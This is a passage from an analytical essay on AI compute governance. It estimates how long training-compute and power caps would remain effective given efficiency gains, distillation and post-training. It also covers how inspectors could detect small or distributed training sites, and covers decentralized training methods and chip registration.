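Real limits may start with a smaller margin. The largest training run with a public estimate, for Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26 operations. Suppose regulators want to prevent any further models at that level. A 10-megawatt site with today's chips can perform about 3.5 × 10^25 operations in 100 days, so the margin is only a factor of 14, even ignoring the efficiency gains since Grok 4's release. A 10-megawatt cap would last 1.9 years with an *s* of 3 and one year with an *s* of 10. The limit of 10^24 operations in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty has a margin of 500, so it would last 5.7 years with an *s* of 3 and 2.7 years with an *s* of 10.

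Nobody really knows how much computation a dangerous capability requires, but a threshold's useful life depends on the logarithm of the margin *M*, so errors in *M* matter less than one might expect. If *s* is 3, overestimating *M* tenfold makes a power cap's useful life 1.6 years shorter than calculated. The uncertainty about *s* is at least as serious, since Epoch AI's 80 percent interval gives a useful life of anywhere from 1.1 to 4.5 years for the same hundredfold margin.

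### Distillation

A developer can save computation by training a small model on the output of a large one, a method called distillation. DistilBERT, an early example based on Google's language model BERT, kept 97 percent of BERT's capabilities but took 3 percent as much computation to train. Estimates of training computation usually count only the computation used to train the smaller model, so a cap that counted the same way would miss most of the computation behind it.

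In the formula, distillation is a one-time reduction in the margin. The limit of 10^24 operations has a margin of 500, so with Ho and colleagues' yearly gain of six, which already excludes distilled models, it lasts 3.5 years without distillation. If developers can cut the computation they need by a factor of 33 by distilling existing models, it lasts 1.5 years. That factor comes from BERT, which was tiny by today's standards, so the factor for a frontier model could be quite different.

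Distillation mostly helps developers catch up. If nobody has trained a model with more than a certain effective compute, there is no stronger model to copy. A treaty that froze the frontier would therefore limit distillation, but legal models could still approach the performance of the best existing ones. Governments can restrict access to a model that runs on a company's servers, but they can't recall one whose parameters anyone can download.

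A treaty could count the large model's training computation toward the small model's total, which would put nearly every copy of a frontier model over the limit. Inspectors would then have to find out where the training text came from, and a developer could truthfully say that AI models wrote much of the text now on the web.

### Computation spent after pretraining

Developers also improve models after pretraining, for example through reinforcement learning. Reasoning models use extra computation on each answer by writing out long intermediate steps. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned that laws based on the scale of pretraining might miss progress from such methods.

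OpenAI's data show how much progress a law could miss. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) writes that GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. The two models are 0.74 units apart on Ho and colleagues' scale. Using the average *k* from Ho and colleagues, a developer would need about 80 times more training computation to gain that much without better methods. Mowshowitz concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, came from work done after pretraining.

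The gains vary across tasks. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that progress sped up on several measures when reinforcement learning, reasoning and more computation per answer arrived together. But progress did not speed up on WeirdML, a coding benchmark that gives models five attempts and no outside tools. Post-training may help most with the kinds of tasks developers train for.

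A limit on training operations can include reinforcement learning, as the one in Scher and colleagues' draft does, but it doesn't include the computation a finished model uses to answer questions. A capacity limit restricts both training and answering questions. Even then, an operator could serve fewer customers and use more computation on each problem.

Pachocki proposes limiting loss, along with other measurements. Companies would agree not to train below a certain loss until they could understand and monitor their models better. The limit would not depend on pretraining efficiency, because a better recipe only gets a developer to it sooner and at lower cost. But it leaves out everything after pretraining. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, raises this objection in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), and he published the company's own loss curve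 in reply.

Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates how quickly models improve when their pretraining loss stays the same. Among open-weight reasoning models, whose parameters anyone can download, capability at a fixed loss rose 52 percent as fast as it did at the open-weight frontier, with an uncertainty range of 35 to 75 percent. If the same holds for closed models, a limit on how low loss can go would at most halve the speed of progress. The slowdown could be smaller, because companies would put more effort into post-training if they could not lower loss further through pretraining.

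Companies could also cheat a loss limit by building a model that predicts ordinary text worse than its abilities warrant. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the example of an extremely capable model that never uses the letter Z. They still think a loss limit would be useful alongside other measures. Another drawback for a treaty is that inspectors would need to run tests on the base model, whereas they can count chips without access to any model.

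### Would a cap slow the gains as well?

Gundlach and colleagues offer some hope to supporters of compute limits. If most efficiency gains grow with scale, halting growth in the size of training runs should also slow those gains. Researchers would also find fewer new ideas, since an idea that helps only in large runs may look unimpressive in small ones. Epoch AI quotes an OpenAI researcher who describes the opposite problem, ideas that work at small scale but fail at large scale. In both cases, developers need large experiments to tell good ideas from bad ones.

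A cap would not undo the gains that developers already get at the permitted scale, and the gains from data seem to continue when scale is fixed. Patel and Han's figure of 1.9-fold a year comes from runs of constant size. If *s* is 1.9, a power cap with a hundredfold margin lasts 4.8 years, compared with 3.2 years if *s* is 3. However, the 1.9 figure excludes post-training. Epoch AI also notes that capabilities improved over the preceding year without much growth in training computation, and it thinks better data explain this more easily than scale does.

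Davidson (2026) argues in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that scale dependence inflates estimates that compare today's methods with those of ten years ago. AI companies probably compare their new recipe with the one they used a few months earlier, at nearly the same scale, a comparison that scale dependence hardly affects. If these comparisons show rapid progress, most of it would continue under a cap, but companies haven't published such figures.

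Ho and colleagues estimate that better algorithms and data would add about 0.3 units of capability a year even if training computation stopped growing, compared with 0.55 units for the frontier as a whole. A freeze on training computation would then slow progress by a little less than half. Their estimates range from 0.1 to 0.5 units, and they assume that gains don't depend on scale. If Gundlach and colleagues are right, a freeze would slow progress more than this.

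### Large computers and the frontier

Better algorithms also help the companies with the most chips, so a small cluster that catches up with today's frontier will still be behind the frontier of its own time. That lead is enough to defend against some dangers. For example, a government with stronger models than any criminal group can use them to find and repair the software flaws that the group's model would exploit. But the lead offers little protection against dangers with no good defense, such as a model that can help a novice make a biological weapon.

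The lead is also short. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best public closed models on December 3, 2026. In cybersecurity, Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026) puts the gap at six to seven months. Chinese companies have stayed this close with far less computing power than their American rivals.

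The lag gives a rough idea of the gap in effective compute. The training computation of notable models has grown about fourfold a year, so with an *s* of 3 to 10, effective compute at the frontier grows 12- to 40-fold a year. A three-month lag then corresponds to a factor of about two, and a seven-month lag to a factor of four to nine. More chips keep a developer ahead, but only by a few months, which is less than the time that would pass between a treaty body's annual reviews.

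This comparison may make followers look stronger than they would be under a cap. Epoch AI thinks distillation may help explain how DeepSeek came close to OpenAI's first reasoning model within months, and a cap would eventually leave followers with nothing better to copy. The lag behind the true frontier is also longer than three months, because American companies have unreleased models. OpenAI's loss chart includes an internal model well ahead of its latest public one.

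### Lowering the threshold

The obvious remedy is to tighten the limit every year by enough to offset *h* and *s*. If *s* is 3, a power cap would have to be divided by 4.2 each year. A 10-megawatt limit would fall to 2.4 megawatts after one year and 135 kilowatts after three. If *s* is 10, it would fall below 4 kilowatts after three years, enough for only a few of today's AI chips.

Thresholds that start low have even less room to fall. Scher and colleagues' draft allows 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored sites. If *s* is 2, the limit would have to fall to two chips within three years, and if *s* is 3, to less than one. Inspectors would have more trouble detecting ever smaller facilities, and states would find it harder to agree on tighter limits than on looser ones like those of the Wassenaar Arrangement.

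Lowering a threshold can therefore gain a few years, especially if the limit starts high and *s* turns out to be low, but it requires a trusted estimate of *s*. Cunningham and colleagues ask AI companies to publish the training computation of their models from 2024 onward, because uncertainty about recent models is one of the data's main weaknesses. A treaty could make such reports compulsory and use them to set each year's reduction. Companies would have some reason to understate their progress, so inspectors would need to rerun a few old training recipes for comparison.

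### Restricting research

Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would go further and restrict research that makes AI training more efficient. Even partial success would make a power cap last longer. If restrictions reduced *s* from 3 to 1.5, a cap with a hundredfold margin would last 6.2 years instead of 3.2. Reducing *s* from 10 to 3 would add a year and a half.

AI research is easier to observe than cryptography because it needs so many chips. This partly answers the usual objection that nobody can control ideas, which the failed attempt to restrict RSA encryption seems to support. According to an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, OpenAI used only about 10 percent of its research computing in 2024 for final training runs and the rest for experiments and other development work. Inspectors who monitored large clusters would see much of that work. A hidden laboratory would struggle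 to test any method whose benefits appear only at large scale.

Research on data, by contrast, can take little computation. Patel and Han's largest runs took 10^19 operations. The 16 H100s that the draft leaves unmonitored could perform one of those runs in about ten minutes. A researcher could test hundreds of ways to filter text on such a cluster without coming near the 10^22 operations at which monitoring begins. AI systems that do research could also speed up this work, although Cunningham and colleagues estimated in September 2026 that the feedback from better AI to faster AI research was not yet strong enough to sustain itself.

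Leaving research unrestricted also has a drawback. Lorica reports Anthropic's concern that companies would spend a pretraining limit finding better ways to train. They could apply all those improvements at once when the limit ended, much as gw thinks OpenAI did in early 2026. If *s* is 3 and research continues at full speed through a three-year cap, developers could then get 27 times as much from every chip.

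## Detection when smaller or scattered facilities suffice

If algorithms improve threefold a year and computing per megawatt rises 40 percent a year, a training run that needs a 100-megawatt site today will need only 10 megawatts in about a year and a half, and one megawatt in a little over three years. Analysts can spot a gigawatt campus in satellite images long before it opens, but a one-megawatt site uses about as much power as a large hospital. Developers can also divide a training run among several sites. Even a treaty with sensible limits could then fail because inspectors didn't know where to look.

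### Three tasks for inspectors

In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) divide enforcement of a hardware treaty into three tasks: tracking new chips until they reach a monitored facility, monitoring the chips already there, and finding chips that nobody has declared. They then ask how each task changes as a violation requires less computing.

Monitoring known chips becomes more expensive but not fundamentally harder, because inspectors check each chip whatever the size of the cluster. As a last resort, they can cut the power. Tracking new chips also remains feasible, since they come from a handful of plants that governments could shut if tracking failed. Finding undeclared chips fails first, because small sites leave fewer traces and inspectors have many more buildings to consider. If tracking works, though, inspectors only need to search for chips made before the treaty began.

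Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for AI agreements and found that most of the detail concerns chips inside monitored facilities. Progress on finding hidden ones may be harder, so they don't conclude that researchers should concentrate on that.

### What is visible at each size

A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts and usually needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, which are economical only above 5 to 10 megawatts. The computers fit into about 2,000 square meters. Only 3 percent of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, so a tower on a building that small stands out. The cooling equipment of a one-megawatt site looks like that of a hospital or supermarket.

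| Capacity in H100-equivalents | Power | Distinctive cooling | Data centers above this power, 2023 estimate | Proposed rule starting here |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | yes | 335–1,325 | ban (Miotti et al.) |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | hardly | – | licensing (Aguirre) |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | no | 10,000–30,000 | licensing (Miotti et al.) |
| 16 | about 0.02 MW | no | – | monitoring (Scher et al.) |

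All three proposals therefore require governments to know about sites that satellites can't reliably identify. Of their capacity limits, only Aguirre's outright cap of 100,000 H100-equivalents is well within the range where satellites can reliably identify sites.

The evidence for the 10-megawatt boundary is thin. It comes from an image classifier by the researcher Joshua Clymer, which found every data center above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 megawatts. A classifier that could find half of all such sites would still miss four in a row about one time in 16. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that they rely on a single analysis and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller facilities.

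Identifying a data center also doesn't show that it contains AI chips. The United States alone has 137 known cryptocurrency mines, which average 75 megawatts, and smelters and paper mills draw steady power too. Utility records can narrow the search, but someone has to visit the remaining sites. Inspectors could visit 1,325 data centers in a year by visiting about 25 a week, but 30,000 would require almost 600 visits a week. The estimates probably miss many Chinese and company-owned sites, and they predate the recent building boom.

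All this assumes that owners aren't trying to hide anything. If they are, Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out undeclared sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. Ownership records put a rough upper limit on how much could be hidden. Epoch AI could name the owners of 15.7 million of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025, and Koopmanschap and Barten think further work would leave about a million unaccounted for. That isn't very reassuring, since it is two thirds of the capacity of Colossus 2. Koopmanschap and Barten also leave out legal obstacles, how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement, and what would happen after inspectors found a violation.

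People may notice facilities that satellites miss. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) expect whistleblower programs and staff interviews to be effective, and both have strong precedents. But a small site employs few people who could report it.

### How several sites train one model

The simplest way to divide a training run is data parallelism. Each site keeps a copy of the model, processes its share of a batch of text and calculates a gradient, the list of numbers used to adjust the model's parameters. The sites average their gradients, update their copies and start on the next batch.

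The amount of data that scattered facilities exchange during training grows with the size of the model. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters. If each number in the gradient takes 32 bits, a home internet connection that uploads 60 megabits a second would need about eight days for one exchange. Training took about 235,000 updates, so with one exchange per update the run would last 5,000 years, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025).

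Large companies can lay their own fiber. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a hypothetical 10-gigawatt training run across 23 sites in the eastern United States, joined by 4,800 kilometers of cable. Each batch would take about five seconds to process, with a target of a quarter of a second for exchanging gradients. Distance would add only 24 milliseconds, because a signal travels a kilometer of fiber in five microseconds. Bandwidth is the larger problem, since a model with 72 trillion parameters would require connections between neighboring sites with 30 times the bandwidth of a major transatlantic cable. Even so, the fiber and switches would cost about $410 million, less than 1 percent of the cost of building the data centers.

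Companies already train this way on a smaller scale. OpenAI used several data centers for GPT-4.5 and Google did so for Gemini 1.5, though neither has said how far apart they were (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, 2025). Nvidia has tested training a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centers 1,000 kilometers apart. Limits on power and cooling are pushing clusters of more than 100,000 chips beyond single data centers (Shilov, *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters*, 2026). Smaller customers can buy such a system too, through a commercial service that presents two data centers 83 kilometers apart as one cluster (Lagonsin, *WhiteFibre launches cross-data-centre AI supercluster*, 2026).

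Developers without their own fiber have to send less data. With DiLoCo, a method from 2023, each site trains alone for up to 500 steps before the sites exchange their accumulated changes, which cuts the traffic up to 500-fold. Developers can also round the changes to 8 or 4 bits, send only the largest ones, or transmit while the chips keep working.

Newer versions require even less coordination. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) describes a method that lets the remaining sites continue when one fails. In a test summarized in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), developers trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four American regions with 236 times less bandwidth than conventional training, and the model performed as well on standard benchmarks. The method in *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) does not require all copies of the model to match after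 each exchange.

These savings reduce efficiency because the copies drift apart between exchanges. Using eight sites instead of one is like losing a third of the computing, and Epoch AI's simple extrapolation suggests that 10,000 sites would need six times as much computation as a single cluster. The quality of the resulting models is also uncertain. *What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?* (2025) points out that most studies compare how well models predict text, and few test how well they do practical tasks after further training.

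Reinforcement learning is easier to spread across sites than pretraining, because each site can generate attempts at a task even with a slightly outdated copy of the model. The start-up Prime Intellect trained its INTELLECT-2 model this way with more than 800 machines or clusters.

### The largest runs over the internet

Kryś and colleagues distinguish distributed training, in which one organization coordinates several sites, from decentralized training, in which many owners contribute chips without a central coordinator. Most projects that call themselves decentralized still have some central coordination, and they are far smaller than the leading companies' training runs.

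INTELLECT-1, an earlier Prime Intellect model with 10 billion parameters, took about 6 × 10^22 operations to train. *Covenant-72B* (2026) presents a model with 72 billion parameters, trained over ordinary internet connections by participants who could join and leave freely. The model is broadly competitive with centrally trained models of similar size. *DiLoCoX* (2025) reports training a model with more than 100 billion parameters over slow connections, but training a larger model doesn't necessarily take more computation.

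Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, puts Covenant-72B at 4.8 × 10^23 operations and calls it the largest published run based on DiLoCo. The run used about a thousandth of the compute estimated for Grok 4. Its total is just under half of the 10^24 limit in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty and 48 times the level at which monitoring would begin. Whether training over the internet matters to a treaty therefore depends heavily on where negotiators set the limit.

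Epoch AI found in December 2025 that the largest decentralized training runs had been growing about 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold for frontier runs. At those rates, decentralized runs would catch up in five and a half years. Epoch AI thinks the methods could probably work at that scale, but it doubts that decentralized runs will catch up this decade because the projects would struggle to gather enough chips.

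Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project so far, simulates proteins. At its peak, it performed 2.4 × 10^18 operations a second, equal to the peak speed of about 2,400 H100s. A network running at that speed for 100 days would match the number of operations in GPT-4's training. Simulating proteins is very different from training a model, so this gives only a rough idea of what volunteers could do, but it suggests that they could pass a limit of 10^24 operations long before one of 10^26.

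### Limits on sites and limits on owners

A limit on the size of a single site does little to restrain a company that can connect several. In Epoch AI's 10-gigawatt example, spreading a 100-day training run over 23 sites would add at most five days. Companies would still prefer one campus, since a network needs more permits and has more equipment that can fail, but a legal limit would outweigh that convenience.

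A low site limit could even make inspections harder. If no site could exceed 10 megawatts, a company that wanted the capacity of Colossus 2 would need about 150 sites, each barely large enough for satellites to identify. With a limit of 100 megawatts, it would need about 15, all of them easy to see. A treaty that relies on outside observation therefore shouldn't set the limit so low that it gives companies a reason to build small sites.

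Limiting each owner's total capacity, wherever the chips are, would remove any gain from dividing a cluster, but applying a strict cluster limit to owners would close almost the entire cloud industry. A cluster limit that made a run of 10^26 operations take at least a year would be around 8,000 H100-equivalents. The largest owners are cloud companies that rent chips to thousands of customers, and the top five owned nearly three million H100-equivalents each, on average, at the end of 2025.

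The limit should therefore apply to the capacity one customer can use, whether owned or rented. A cloud company can check what a customer rents from it, but not what they rent elsewhere. Kryś and colleagues warn that regulators will struggle to detect a run divided among providers unless the providers share information. A confidential central register of large customers would help, though cloud companies would probably resist it.

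Decentralized training is harder to cover, because a thousand owners could each stay below the limit. Lawmakers could hold the organizer responsible for the total, but some developers want networks with no organizer. Regulators would then have nobody to hold responsible and no single place to stop the run. According to Kryś and colleagues, no training project had run entirely without an organizer by mid-2025.

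Governments could also treat each country as one owner, limit its total number of chips, and let its government divide them up. That would avoid disputes about subsidiaries and customers, but each side would need to know how many chips the other had.

To prevent large training runs in declared facilities, inspectors would limit communication between groups of chips. Training methods that use less bandwidth also weaken these limits. If developers can train with hundreds of times less traffic, the limits have to be hundreds of times stricter. Scher and Thiergart still consider such limits promising, because the text a model reads and writes takes up far less bandwidth than gradients.

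### Counting chips at the source

Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips instead of searching for secret data centers, partly because distributed training lets many sites train one model together. Inspectors can record a chip when it leaves the packaging plant, and the record is equally useful whether the chip goes to a gigawatt campus or a university basement. Koopmanschap and Barten expect a few companies to keep making most AI chips for some years. They also think nobody could currently build a secret fab for these chips, and that such a fab would be easier to find than a small data center.

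Rahman adds that scattered training needs more chips for the same result, so a register that covers most chips still constrains it. Registration is therefore a better answer to scattered training than any limit on building size.

Inspectors also have to know where a chip goes after delivery. They could begin with visits and security cameras. Later, they could verify a chip's approximate location by timing its replies to servers in known places. Nothing travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within one millisecond is at most 150 kilometers from the server. This works only if the chip can protect the secret key that identifies it, and Scher and Thiergart think existing chips may not be secure enough against a determined government.

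A register that starts with new chips also misses those already sold. Governments can't simply wait for undeclared chips to wear out, because better algorithms make the ones that still work more useful in the meantime. If half of them failed in three years while algorithms improved threefold a year, the rest could together do 13 times as much useful training as the whole stock could at the start.

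Gaming cards are a further gap. They don't use high-bandwidth memory, so a count of packages that contain it would miss them, and Koopmanschap and Barten leave them out of their analysis. A treaty could extend the register to all high-end chips if developers became able to reach a dangerous capability with gaming cards. But in 2022, such a register would have been over a hundred times as long as one for data center AI chips, and most of the chips on it would have belonged to people not involved in AI development.
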